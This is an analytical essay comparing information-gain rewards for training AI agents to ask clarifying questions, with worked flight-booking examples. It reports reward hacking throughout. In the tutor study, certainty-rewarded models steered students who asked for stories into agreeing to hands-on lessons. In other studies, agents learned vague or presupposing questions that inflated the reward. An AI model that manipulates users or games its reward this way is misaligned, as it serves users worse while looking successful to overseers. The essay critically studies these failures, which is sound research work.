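The question's share can be positive on average only if the scorer's starting probabilities were wrong. Let *p*(*g*) be how often customers in context *x* really have goal *g*. The agent chooses its question without knowing the goal, so the question doesn't alter these frequencies. The average question's share is then

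$$\sum_g p(g)\,\log\frac{P(g \mid x,Q)}{P(g \mid x)} = D\big(p \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x)\big) - D\big(p \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x,Q)\big)$$

where *D*(*p* ‖ *P*) is the divergence of the true frequencies *p* from the scorer's probabilities *P*. If the starting probabilities match the true frequencies, the first term is zero. The second term can't be negative, so the question's share is at most zero.

If the scorer starts with a 60% probability that the traveller wants the morning flight, but 90% of travellers want it, the question's share averages +0.324. The agent is then rewarded for wording that corrects the scorer's mistake about travellers in general, even though the agent has learned nothing about this traveller.

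Such errors seem likely in practice, because the scorer has to predict the exact text of a goal. One example goal in the paper includes a name, a zip code, an order number, two descriptions of sneakers and a gift card number. A question that repeats words from the goal could make that text easier to predict, even if the customer's answer adds nothing.

Deng and colleagues compare two questions from this conversation. One asks the customer to confirm an exchange for grey leather sneakers in size 10. The customer says "yes" with some irritation, and the question scores −0.054 natural-log units per token. The other assumes the same exchange and asks how the customer will pay, which brings out the gift card number and scores +0.650. The researchers attribute the negative score to a length penalty, but the formula divides by the length of the goal and has no term for the length of the conversation,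 so the drop must come from how the extra text affected the scorer. The example shows that the formula doesn't always reward a redundant confirmation. It doesn't show what happens when a guess is wrong, because the assumption about the sneakers was correct in both questions.

The training curves don't separate the question's effect from the answer's either. The probability of the goal before the exchange stayed roughly level, while the gap between it and the probability afterwards tended to widen. Deng and colleagues infer that the model was learning to obtain more evidence from customers. But the "after" curve includes the effects of both the question and the answer. To separate them, the researchers would also need to measure the probability after the question alone.

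Even with accurate starting probabilities, the training algorithm can weaken the protection. Like GRPO, it compares each question's reward with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only copies of the aisle-seat question and decisions not to ask, which earn zero. The aisle-seat question then scores above average for a morning traveller and below average by about the same amount for an evening traveller, because the division removes most of the difference in size between +0.551 and −1.8. If 60% of travellers want the morning flight, training favours the aisle-seat question over not asking, even though its average reward is negative. "Morning or evening?" would score higher than both if the agent sometimes asked it.

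### Removing only the reply

One way to remove the question's share is to keep the question in both contexts and take out only the reply. Kong and colleagues do this in InfoPO, but they measure the effect on the agent's next action. Their reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, o_t) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, \varnothing)\Big]$$

Here π gives the agent's own probabilities for its actions, *h* is the history including the question, *o* is the reply, *L* is the number of tokens in the next action, and ∅ is the placeholder "No information found."

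This reward measures whether the reply influenced the assistant, not whether the assistant understood the user. Suppose the assistant already plans to book an aisle seat on the morning flight and asks the aisle-seat question first. After "yes", the probability that it makes the booking is 90%. If it saw the placeholder instead, the probability would be 30%. The reply earns log₂(0.9/0.3) = 1.58 bits, before the division by *L*, even if the traveller wanted the evening flight, because the "yes" made the planned booking more likely. A "no" would also earn credit if it made the assistant book a window seat on the same flight.

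Kong and colleagues prove that their reward equals, on average, the information the reply provides about the agent's next action. But the formula above uses a placeholder for comparison, while the proof uses the agent's average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given. If 80% of users say "yes" and the agent never books an aisle seat after "no", the average probability of this booking is 72%, and the reward for "yes" is only 0.32 bits. If every user says "yes", the reward is zero because the reply was predictable. With the placeholder, the reward is 1.58 bits in both cases.

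The researchers tested whether the placeholder's wording matters by trying another sentence, random tokens and a repeated blank token. They found no significant difference in the size of the effect. All of these placeholders remove the reply, so the test doesn't show how the reward would compare with an average over possible replies.

A second theorem sets a minimum on the information an agent needs to identify the user's intent reliably. For example, it needs 1 bit to choose correctly every time between two equally likely flights. Meeting the minimum is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can collect plenty of information about seats and still book the wrong flight.

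InfoPO also rewards success at the task, which should discourage wrong bookings. But it gives the information reward the most weight when all the conversations in a group have the same outcome. This was common early in training, occurring in 31–42% of groups on two benchmarks and 76–81% on a third. Suppose a traveller wants the evening flight, but the assistant assumes the morning one in every conversation. All the conversations fail and get the same task reward, so the information reward determines which questions are reinforced. The task reward therefore offers the least protection when the assistant always makes the same wrong guess.

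Li and colleagues also keep the question and remove the reply, but they check the result against the correct final answer *y\**. A frozen model, *P*ref, supplies the probabilities:

$$IG_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, Q, A) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, Q, \varnothing)$$

This is the answer's share from the previous section, with the correct final answer in place of the user's goal. If the scorer already moves to 88% when it reads the aisle-seat question, that change appears in both terms and cancels. The question's average reward is then −0.026, so the formula gives no incentive to ask it.

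The scorer may instead stay at 60% when the reply is missing and accept the built-in guess only after the user replies without objecting. The answer is then credited with the full change, and the average should be −0.389 bits. But Li and colleagues limit the score to between −0.5 and 2 natural-log units, or −0.72 and 2.89 bits. The gain for morning travellers stays at 0.551 bits, while the loss for evening travellers shrinks from 1.8 to 0.72, so the average rises to +0.042. With this limit, the question has a positive average score if the guess is right more than about 57% of the time, compared with 77% without it.

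Their method also adds a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation. On an ambiguous request, the agent gains 0.3 if it asked at least one clarifying question and loses 0.3 if it asked none. The bonus doesn't depend on what the question was, so the aisle-seat question earns the same bonus as "Morning or evening?"

### Choosing questions by predicted gain

Other methods use a formula only to choose among candidate questions, so the score depends on how a model expects the user to answer. In Uncertainty of Thoughts, Hu and colleagues score the predicted split between "yes" and "no". If the two groups of possibilities have probabilities *p*ʸ and *p*ⁿ, the score is

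$$\frac{-p_y\log_2 p_y - p_n\log_2 p_n}{1 + |p_y - p_n|/\lambda}$$

where λ controls how heavily the formula penalizes an uneven split. The experiments treat all possibilities as equally likely at the start.

If the model predicts that travellers on both flights would say "yes" to the aisle seat, the score is correctly zero. But the model might put the evening flight under "no", because an evening traveller has no seat on the morning flight. The split is then even, and the question gets the highest possible score of 1. Real travellers answer about the seat, and 80% say "yes", so the method eliminates the evening flight for them and the morning flight for the other 20%. This leaves only the wrong flight for 44% of travellers, whereas booking the morning flight without asking would have been wrong for 40%.

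Each possibility goes into only one group, so "yes" and "no" can't both favour the morning flight over the evening one. But if the evening flight was never on the list, both answers can leave unchanged the guess that it was the morning flight. The aisle-seat question then scores well because it divides the morning options by seat, but neither answer adds the evening flight to the list.

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, also allows for answers that the user's intent doesn't fully determine. The aisle-seat question scores zero if the model correctly predicts that 80% of travellers on each flight would say "yes". If it wrongly predicts 10% for evening travellers, the question scores 0.378, although the real gain is still zero. These methods also choose the highest-scoring candidate, which favours questions whose value the model has overestimated.

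### The same question under each reward

The table gives averages in bits except where noted. It omits both the rewards for completing the task and any division by text length. Not asking a question earns zero under every reward that measures a change.

| Reward | What it compares | "Morning or evening?" | Aisle-seat question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty level (Wan and colleagues) | Current entropy with the maximum | 1.00 every turn | 0.48 every turn |
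| Certainty change (same paper) | Entropy before and after | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Divergence (same paper) | Beliefs before and after | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy level (same paper) | Probability of the truth with chance | 0.50 every turn, as a probability | 0.08 every turn, as a probability |
| Accuracy change (same paper) | Probability of the truth before and after | 0.48, as a probability | 0.06, as a probability |
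| Log-accuracy change (same paper) | Log probability of the truth before and after | 0.97 | −0.39 |
| Settled attributes (Sun and colleagues) | Entropy of each settled attribute with zero | 0.97 | 0.97 if the parser accepts the guess, plus 0.72 for the seat |
| Goal likelihood (Deng and colleagues) | Log probability of the true goal without and with the exchange | 0.97 | −0.39 |
| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | Log probability of the next action without and with the reply | Depends on the next action | 1.58 after "yes" in the example |
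| Answer likelihood (Li and colleagues) | Log probability of the correct answer without and with the reply | 0.97 | −0.03 if the question alone moves the scorer, +0.04 if only the reply does |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu and colleagues) | Sizes of the predicted "yes" and "no" groups | 1.00 if asked as a yes-or-no question | 1.00 if the model puts evening under "no", otherwise 0 |
| BED-LLM (Choudhury and colleagues) | Predictability of the answer without and with the intent | 0.97 | 0.38 if the model wrongly expects "no" from most evening travellers, otherwise 0 |

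## What happened when a tutor model was rewarded for certainty about its student?

Wan and colleagues trained some tutors with rewards for certainty and others with rewards for accuracy on the same task, so the two rewards can be compared directly. The tutors rewarded for certainty ended up pushing hands-on lessons, even on students who had asked for stories.

### The models and the students

The lessons come from Education Dialogue, a 2024 dataset by Shani and colleagues in which a teacher explains a topic to a student over several turns. Each simulated student prefers to learn either through stories or through hands-on activities. The tutor has to find out which during the lesson.

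Training uses four language models. The tutor, the student and a grader that scores finished lessons are versions of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, according to *deepmind curio*, a commentary on the paper. The fourth is the fixed scorer, a larger Gemma 7B, which updates its probabilities for the two learning styles after each reply from the student.

The grader gives one reward at the end, for the whole lesson. It doesn't receive the student's true preference, so it can't directly check whether the lesson suited that student.

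Wan and colleagues added the turn-by-turn rewards partly to stop the tutor from neglecting some of its students. They argue that when some kinds of user are more common in the training data, a model tends to learn behaviour that works for the majority and then stops exploring. Rewarding the tutor for learning about each student was meant to prevent this.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, compare pairs of conversations, one from a tutor trained with an added reward and one from a baseline tutor trained only on the grader's score. For each pair, Gemini chose the conversation in which the tutor adapted better to the student's true preference and, separately, the conversation that was better overall. A tutor no different from the baseline should win about half of the comparisons.

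### Every hands-on student and no story student

These are the win rates against the baseline in the July 2025 version of the paper:

| Added reward | Adapting to students who prefer stories | Adapting to students who prefer hands-on work | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty level | 0% | 100% | 26.58% |
| Certainty change | 0% | 96% | 34.81% |

The certainty rewards produced a tutor that was better than the baseline for nearly all students of one kind and worse for all students of the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the averages for adapting are 50% and 48%, so somebody who saw only the averages would conclude that the rewards had made almost no difference.

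The two rewards also failed in the same way. Rewarding the level of certainty did somewhat worse on quality than rewarding the change in certainty, but the two did equally badly for students who preferred stories. We might have expected the reward for the level to cause more trouble, because the model receives it again on every turn.

The baseline also had a fault that affects how we should read these percentages. Wan and colleagues found that it had settled on a style they call "role-playing video", which matched neither preference but got undeservedly high marks from the grader. Beating it with hands-on students was therefore fairly easy. The certainty-trained tutors' loss in every comparison with story students is more striking, because they adapted to those students worse than a tutor that had learned to offer everyone the same compromise.

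The quality results vary more between versions of the paper than the adapting results do. In another version, an entropy-trained tutor scored 0.5% on adapting to one kind of student and 96% on the other, an average of 48.25%, which is almost the same as in the July version. But the quality judge preferred that tutor in 64.75% of comparisons, even though it was ignoring half of its students. Both certainty-trained tutors in the July version lost most of their quality comparisons.

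The July figures don't show that the judge noticed the problem either. The added rewards generally lowered quality, even some that made the tutor adapt better, so a low score could have had other causes. A developer who monitored only conversation quality would have had no reliable sign that the tutor was steering its students.

The accuracy rewards did much better, and Wan and colleagues report that all of them significantly improved how well the tutor adapted. Rewarding a change also lowered quality less than rewarding a level. The tutor rewarded for the change in log accuracy was the clear exception to the general decline in quality. The judge rated its conversations significantly higher than those of the baseline and of every other tutor with an added reward.

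### How the tutor changed a student's answer

In one published conversation with the tutor rewarded for the change in certainty, the student asks to learn through stories. The tutor replies that it too prefers hands-on learning, although the student has expressed no such preference. The student doesn't point this out, and comes to agree that it would like hands-on learning.

The tutor's reply contains a presupposition, even though it is a statement. "I'll have coffee too" takes for granted that somebody else is having coffee. Likewise, when the tutor says it prefers hands-on learning too, it takes for granted that somebody else does, and here that can only be the student. The student could have objected by repeating its request for stories. Instead it went along with the tutor, and the conversation then contained the student's own words in favour of hands-on work.

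With the aisle-seat question, the traveller said nothing about the flight and the scorer misread the silence. The student, however, did express the preference the scorer was looking for, so a scorer could read the conversation carefully and still be wrong about the preference in the student's instructions.

The tutor trained on log accuracy also began with a guess. In its published conversation, it opens by offering a hands-on activity, and the student corrects it. The offer works much like a confirmation question. Because this reward is grounded, it rises when the correction moves the scorer towards stories.

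Both tutors therefore leaned towards hands-on work, but they responded differently to a student who wanted something else. Two conversations can't show how common either response was, though the win rates suggest that the first is typical of certainty-trained tutors with story students.

### What persuasion earns under each reward

The certainty rewards don't obviously favour persuading the student, because a tutor that listened to the request for stories and acted on it would also have left the scorer fairly certain. An example with made-up probabilities shows what else is needed for the rewards to favour persuasion.

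Suppose the scorer starts at 50/50. The student asks for stories, and the scorer moves to 90% for stories. On the next turn, the tutor either accepts this, leaving the scorer where it is, or persuades the student to say that it prefers hands-on work, which moves the scorer to 95% for hands-on. The rewards over the two turns are then as follows, in bits except where noted:

| Reward | Tutor accepts the request | Tutor persuades the student |
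|---|---|---|
| Certainty level | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Certainty change | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Divergence | 0.53 | 3.41 |
| Accuracy level, as a probability | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy change, as a probability | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Log-accuracy change | 0.85 | −3.32 |

The certainty rewards favour persuasion here only because it leaves the scorer 95% certain instead of 90%. If the scorer ended at 90% either way, the tutor would earn the same reward, so a slight difference in the scorer's certainty can decide what the tutor learns to do. A tutor that always argues for hands-on work may also reach high certainty more reliably than one that has to wait for a clear statement from each student.

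The divergence reward has a much stronger bias. From a 50/50 start, the first step earns the same reward as it would for a drop in entropy, because the divergence from an even split equals the maximum entropy minus the current entropy. But a later shift from 90% stories to 95% hands-on earns 2.88 bits in a single turn. On these numbers, changing the student's mind earns more than six times as much as accepting its request. However, the steering that Wan and colleagues describe came from the entropy rewards. This calculation covers only the incentive that the divergence formula creates.

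All three accuracy rewards favour accepting the request, whether the scorer ends at 90% or 95%. They differ when the tutor steers everyone towards hands-on work. If the two kinds of student are equally common and the scorer ends at 95% for hands-on with every student, accuracy changes by an average of zero, while log accuracy changes by an average of −1.20 bits. The log reward therefore gives the tutor a stronger reason to abandon the strategy. This may have contributed to the better conversations, but the experiment doesn't establish why this reward scored highest on quality.

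### "Controlling behavior"

Wan and colleagues call the result "controlling behavior". They say the tutor tries to "convince the classifier that the user belongs to one particular type" when it should adapt to the user's real type. The classifier is the scorer. They regard this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a weakness in how the reward is computed.

The win rates fit this account but don't establish all of it. At least three things could have made the scorer more certain about hands-on work: the tutor's own words, the student's agreement, and the activities that filled the rest of the lesson. The scorer is given all three together, after the student has replied. To separate them, the researchers could have run the scorer on the same conversations with either the tutor's or the student's lines removed.

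The tutor may instead have collapsed into one teaching style. Teaching everyone through hands-on activities would produce similar win rates even if the tutor never tried to change what a student said. The published conversation suggests this is not the whole explanation, because the tutor does more in it than continue with an activity. But Wan and colleagues also describe a tutor that insists on the hands-on style after the student has asked for stories, which could be either an attempt to persuade the student or a result of the collapse.

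The reward also doesn't explain why the favoured style was hands-on, since certainty about stories would have earned just as much. Both certainty rewards led to the same style, which hints that something they shared was responsible. For instance, the scorer might have recognized hands-on lessons more confidently, or the student might have been easier to persuade towards that style. The researchers suggest that models may push users towards preferences that are easier to cater to, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

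The student was easy to persuade. *deepmind curio* criticizes the simulated student in the sample conversations for mindlessly agreeing with whatever the tutor suggested. The strategy would have earned less reward with a student that held to the preference in its instructions, so the size of the effect depends on this particular 2B model as well as on the reward.

The study also treats each student's preference as fixed. That is reasonable here, because the "true" preference is part of the set-up and the tutor's remark gave the student no reason to change its mind. But a real student might ask for stories, try an experiment and come to prefer experiments. An accuracy reward based on the original preference would then penalize the tutor, even though it hadn't manipulated the student.

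The evidence about presupposing questions in particular is indirect. Wan and colleagues measured whether tutors adapted, but didn't count how often they used each form of question. The tutors steered with statements and proposals as well as questions, so we can't say what share of the effect came from yes-or-no questions that assumed the answer. The researchers did measure the broader failure, in which a tutor earns reward for certainty while serving some of its students worse.

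### The same rewards on a task with a right answer

Certainty rewards worked well on the paper's other task, in which the model acts as a health adviser, talks to a user over several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. Each user's profile determines which strategy is right, and the adviser receives the final reward only if it recommends that one.

Before reinforcement learning, the adviser chose correctly 54% of the time. Training on the final reward alone raised this to 68.5%. Adding an entropy reward raised it to between 82% and 84%, close to the 87.5% that Wan and colleagues achieved with their best reward. *deepmind curio* identifies that reward as the change in accuracy.

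The likely reason is that the final reward depended on the user's true type. An adviser could earn the entropy reward by making the scorer certain of the wrong type, but a recommendation based on that belief would lose the final reward. The tutor faced no penalty like this because its grader had no access to the student's preferences. A reward for certainty may therefore do little harm when success depends on being right about the user.

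The two tasks differ in other ways, though. A user whose answers come from a detailed profile may be harder to persuade than a student with a single stated preference, and that alone could have protected the adviser. Success rates also don't show how the adviser failed in the remaining 16–18% of conversations, so it may have steered some of those users in the same way that the tutor steered students who asked for stories.

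## How often do such questions appear in training experiments?

We don't know. In a limited search, we found no study that sorted an assistant's questions into presupposing, leading and confirmation questions and compared how many of each it asked before and after training on an information reward. The tutor experiment didn't do this either. The closest measurements are counts of other kinds of bad questions and tests of how models check their guesses without such training.

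### Questions that obtain nothing

Li and colleagues reward a question when the user's reply helps a frozen scorer predict the correct answer. They describe two main kinds of failed question. In *self-completion*, the model writes both a question and a plausible answer to it, so the simulated user never gets to reply. The travel assistant might write, "Morning or evening? Morning, then." In *declarative reformulation*, the model restates the request instead of asking anything. Here the travel assistant might write, "You'd like to fly on Tuesday."

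Removing the bonus for asking about ambiguous requests roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the shares themselves, so the share could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

The total number of failed questions probably fell without the bonus, because the model asked far fewer questions. With the bonus, it asked a question in response to about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without it, the figures were 17% and 4%. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so the model asked questions on roughly 36% of all requests with the bonus and 6% without it. If it asked the same number of questions each time, twice the failure rate on a sixth as many conversations gives about a third as many failed questions. Reporting presupposing questions only as a share of all questions, and not also as a share of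 users, could mislead in the same way.

In self-completion, as in a presupposing question, the assistant supplies the user's answer. It also does this when it restates a request and adds a guess, such as "You'd like to fly on Tuesday morning." Li and colleagues don't separate restatements like this from ones that only repeat the request.

Most presupposing questions wouldn't count as failures in this scheme. Suppose a user wants a company's operating loss for 2019, and the model asks, "Should I give the 2018 figure in thousands?" This is a real question that the user can answer, but the answer settles the units without correcting the year.

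The appendix quotes three questions that the trained model asked about general-knowledge queries. One begins "Do you mean" and continues with a full version of the query, which makes it a confirmation question. The other two are neutral and ask which year and which episode the user has in mind. Three chosen examples can't be used to estimate a frequency, but they show that a model trained with a grounded reward may still ask for confirmation.

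Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a related fault in a small model that asks about incomplete software bug reports. After practising on example questions, the model often asked for details already in the report. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a filter that gave no reward to a set of questions if more than half were redundant. Most sets failed this filter early in the training.

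They explain that without the filter, a model told that a build fails with exit code 1 could ask what exit code the build returns. The user can easily answer, so the question scores well on answerability, but the answer adds nothing new. A presupposing question can also earn credit for an answer that adds nothing new, but in this example the user stated the exit code, so asking about it doesn't treat a false guess as fact.

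### A check for a different exploit

Kong and colleagues labeled questions by type, but to look for a different way of exploiting an information reward. Their reward depends on how much a reply changes the agent's next action, so an agent might learn to ask broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies that lack the information the task needs.

Their main protection is a *gate*, which sets how much the information reward counts beside the task reward. It depends on the standard deviation *s* of the task rewards across the conversations from one request:

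$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s/T}}$$

where *T* is a constant that the designer chooses. Training multiplies the information part of the learning signal by *g* and by a fixed weight β, then adds the task part. If every conversation has the same outcome, *s* is zero and *g* is ½, its highest value. As the outcomes spread out, *g* falls towards zero.

The gate's effect depends on *T*. Kong and colleagues ran five conversations per request. If one succeeds and scores 1 while the other four score 0, *s* is about 0.4. The gate is then about 0.3 on two of their benchmarks, where *T* was 0.5, and below 0.001 on the third, a customer-service benchmark where *T* was 0.05. With task rewards of 0 or 1, the gate can therefore turn the information reward almost completely off on the customer-service tasks, but it can remove only about half of that reward's weight on the other two benchmarks.

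The researchers examined the questions in the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. They called a question *targeted* if it asked for at least one item on a list of relevant details, such as an order number or an email address, and *generic* if it was a broad opener that named no such detail.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-reward turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
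| Generic open questions among the highest-reward turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Everything else among the highest-reward turns | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Average information reward, targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic open questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The first three rows are shares of the highest-reward turns, not of all the agent's questions. A type of question could have a small share because it earns little or because the agent rarely asks it. The average rewards help distinguish these explanations. Generic questions earned less than targeted ones in the version with the gate and more in the version without it. Both versions use the same formula for the information reward, so the difference must come from how the two trained agents behave.

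The version without the gate uses a fixed weight. If that amounts to setting *g* to 1, removing the gate also made the information reward count at least twice as much, so some of the rise in generic questions could come from the extra weight rather than from the lost link to task outcomes.

This check would miss confirmation questions and presupposing questions, because it classifies questions by the details they mention. "Is your order number 4471?" would probably count as targeted because it mentions an order number. So would "Shall I refund order 4471 to your gift card?", which asks about the payment method while assuming the order. An agent that drifted towards such questions could therefore raise the reassuring figure of 58.8%. Kong and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from their definition.

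Another of their checks would also miss presupposing questions. On the customer-service benchmark, they sorted the agent's actions by quality and found an average information reward of 0.380 for good actions and 0.017 for meaningless ones. But any message that isn't empty and doesn't repeat earlier content counts as good, so a newly worded presupposing question would too.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version with no task reward, which is the closest they came to using an information reward on its own. It scored well below the full method. One model's average score across all the tasks was 0.267 before training, 0.312 after training on the information reward alone, and 0.455 with the full method. The other model's scores were 0.326, 0.319 and 0.481, so training on the information reward alone made it slightly worse. The questions this version learned to ask would be valuable evidence,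 but the check on question types covers only the versions with and without the gate, both of which kept the task reward.

### Habits from before the reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Li and colleagues ran five conversations per request with up to three questions in each, so a group could contain up to 15 questions. If 1% of a model's questions are presupposing, about 14% of groups of 15 will include at least one, compared with about 79% if 10% are. A faulty reward therefore has many more chances to reinforce the habit in a model that already tends to build its guesses into its questions. A count made after training would also include the questions such a model was already asking, even if the reward had added none.

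*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a related habit with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was that the numbers must increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" can propose 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 1, 2, 3, which doesn't. Both get a "yes" because both increase, but only the "yes" to 1, 2, 3 shows that the guess is wrong.

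Six of Wason's 29 participants gave the correct rule on their first attempt. They had averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models 80 games of this kind, with up to 45 rounds in each. In every round the model stated its current guess and then proposed three numbers to test. A program checked whether the numbers fitted the guess. The researchers tried 11 set-ups, counting a model separately with and without written reasoning. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between 58% and 88% of the tests in each set-up fitted the guess.

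Three of the models appear both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Tests that contradicted the guess, without reasoning → with reasoning | Games in which the model found the rule, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% → 13% | 6% → 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% → 16% | 23% → 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 12% | 33% → 41% |

Reasoning helped all three find more rules, even though they ran tests against their guesses less often. Among models in the same mode, however, those that ran more such tests tended to find more rules.

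The habit also varies with the task and the instructions. In a second game, where the models had to work out which objects switch on a machine, their ratios ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In the number game, the researchers tried two kinds of instruction that psychologists had developed to make people consider alternatives. Averaged over both, the instructions raised success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with one instruction and fell to 13% with the other.

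Preferring tests that fit the current guess isn't always a fault. Klayman and Ha (1987) pointed out that such a test can still refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their measure by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad.

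This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about presupposing questions. A fitting test is like the confirmation question "Do you want a morning flight?", because a "no" would count against the guess. The experiment therefore suggests that untrained models lean towards confirmation, not that they word their questions so that no answer can prove them wrong.

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) counted the types of questions asked by a model, again one with no information reward. Llama-3.3 70B had up to 50 questions to identify an everyday object, with no restrictions on wording. Across 858 games, 94.1% of its questions were closed, and 21.7% were direct guesses such as "Is the object a table?" It identified the object in only 39.4% of the games. When the researchers required open questions for everything except guesses, it succeeded in 97.4%, so the model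 could use open questions effectively but usually didn't ask them unless required to.

A direct guess is a confirmation question, so these figures show that confirmation questions can be common without any reward for certainty. But a player wins this game by guessing, and guesses became more frequent in later turns, so we can't assume that the 21.7% rate would apply to an assistant helping a customer.

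Hutson and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways. In the first, a language model reads each answer and updates a belief about the object's properties, and the score is the divergence between the old and new beliefs. In the second, a program removes objects that don't match the answer from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and the score is the drop in entropy. Direct guesses scored slightly above the average question on the first measure (by 0.08 standard deviations) and slightly below it on the second (by 0.13).

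One possible reason follows from the formula, though Hutson and colleagues don't offer it. The belief starts empty, and the divergence calculation assigns a prior probability of 10⁻¹² to any property that hasn't come up before. If the player asks whether the object is a table and hears "no", the language model can add "not a table" as a new property. A new property that takes up 10% of the belief adds about 3.7 bits to the score, however little it narrows the search.

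The database measure is also imperfect, because ConceptNet has many gaps. Overall, the language model's scores predicted game length better. A rise of one standard deviation went with games 43% shorter, compared with 19% for the database. A score can therefore be useful on average even if it overrates one type of question.

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) allowed only yes-or-no questions, so it can't show how often models choose them. The player had to identify one of 40 cities. A separate model crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out, so the score depended on those eliminations rather than on the player's confidence.

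Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.35 bits per question when it couldn't see the list of remaining cities, and a version trained further on language games gained 0.40. The difference is small compared with the statistical error, and it disappeared when the models could see the list (0.64 against 0.63). The extra training didn't reward information gain, so the result doesn't show what such a reward would do.

Untrained models also ask many weak questions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned without seeing the list, the questions it chose gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones it had considered would have gained 0.94. So a weak question from a trained model doesn't by itself show that a reward caused it.

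### Holding on to a first guess without an information reward

Agents can also become more likely to stick to their guesses when they are rewarded only for getting the task right. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to question a simulated patient and then answer a medical question. Their measure of how consistently the agent kept to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

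The patient's answers also mattered less after training. Replacing them all with "Unknown" lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to 55.5 afterwards. Zou and colleagues conclude that the agent had become stubborn and was relying on the information it had at the start.

Some of the extra consistency may be justified. Without useful answers, the trained agent scored 55.5 and the untrained one 30.5, so the trained agent's first judgments were probably much better and it had less reason to change them. The study also didn't record whether the agent built those judgments into its questions. Even so, if an agent trained with an information reward starts changing its guesses less often, an experimenter can't attribute the change to that reward without also training an agent on outcomes alone.

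### The count that would settle the question

A simple first step needs no training. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that writes several candidate questions for a request, measures how much each one reduces the entropy of the model's possible answers, and keeps the question with the largest reduction as training data. Labelling the presupposing questions among the candidates would show whether the method selects them more often than their share of the candidates would predict, but not how much a model would change if it were trained on the selected questions.

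Measuring how often such questions appear requires four copies of the same starting model. One would receive no further training, and another would train on task outcomes alone. The other two would train on outcomes plus an information reward, self-measured for one and grounded for the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the requests, the simulated user and the limit on questions.

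To measure the effect of training, it is important to compare models that started out the same. Vijayvargiya and colleagues labelled questions by topic and found that 26.4% of their trained model's questions were about error messages and similar evidence, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. Their reward favoured such questions and may well have caused the difference, but GPT-5 is a different model, so the two may have differed before the training.

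People who don't know which copy wrote each question would then label it as neutral, confirmation, leading or presupposing. They would also record whether the user had already stated what the question assumes, and whether that assumption was true. A question about "your morning flight" is harmless if the user has asked for a morning flight. The results should include both the share of questions that are presupposing and the share of conversations with at least one such question, because the copies may differ in how many questions they ask.

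The labelling would be manageable, since researchers would need about 435 questions from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the 5% significance level, if the questions were independent. Repeating the training would take more resources, because each kind of training would need several runs. Two runs of the same method can produce different habits, and each result that Li and colleagues report comes from a single run.

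If presupposing questions became more common only under the self-measured reward, that reward would be the likely cause. If they increased just as much when only outcomes were rewarded, the cause would be something all the training runs shared, such as a simulated user who rarely objects. If they were already common in the starting model and no reward changed their share, they would have come from the model's earlier training.

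## How do simulated users and people respond to a question that assumes the answer?

A presupposing question helps the assistant only if the user doesn't challenge the assumption. How readily simulated users object during training therefore affects which questions the assistant learns to ask. After training, people have to notice the assumption themselves. Neither simulated users nor people object reliably, and they object in different situations.

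### A simulated user that helps too much

Deng and colleagues ran into a related problem in preliminary experiments with the standard simulated customer from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The customer has instructions to reveal its goal gradually and talk naturally. When the assistant asked something like "Is there any additional information?", the customer responded by revealing the next part of its goal. The assistant soon learned to repeatedly ask vague questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed in harder tasks that needed precise questions. The paper gives no figures for this. The information gain was real, since the customer did reveal its goal, but it came from the customer's helpfulness rather than the question.

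Deng and colleagues responded with a *strict simulator*, a simulated customer with longer instructions. If a question is vague, the strict customer answers "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the assistant to be more specific. It must not invent details, and if asked about something its instructions leave out, it must say it doesn't remember. If the assistant produces placeholder text instead of a question, the customer replies, "Who are you talking to?" They trained against this customer and went back to the standard one for testing.

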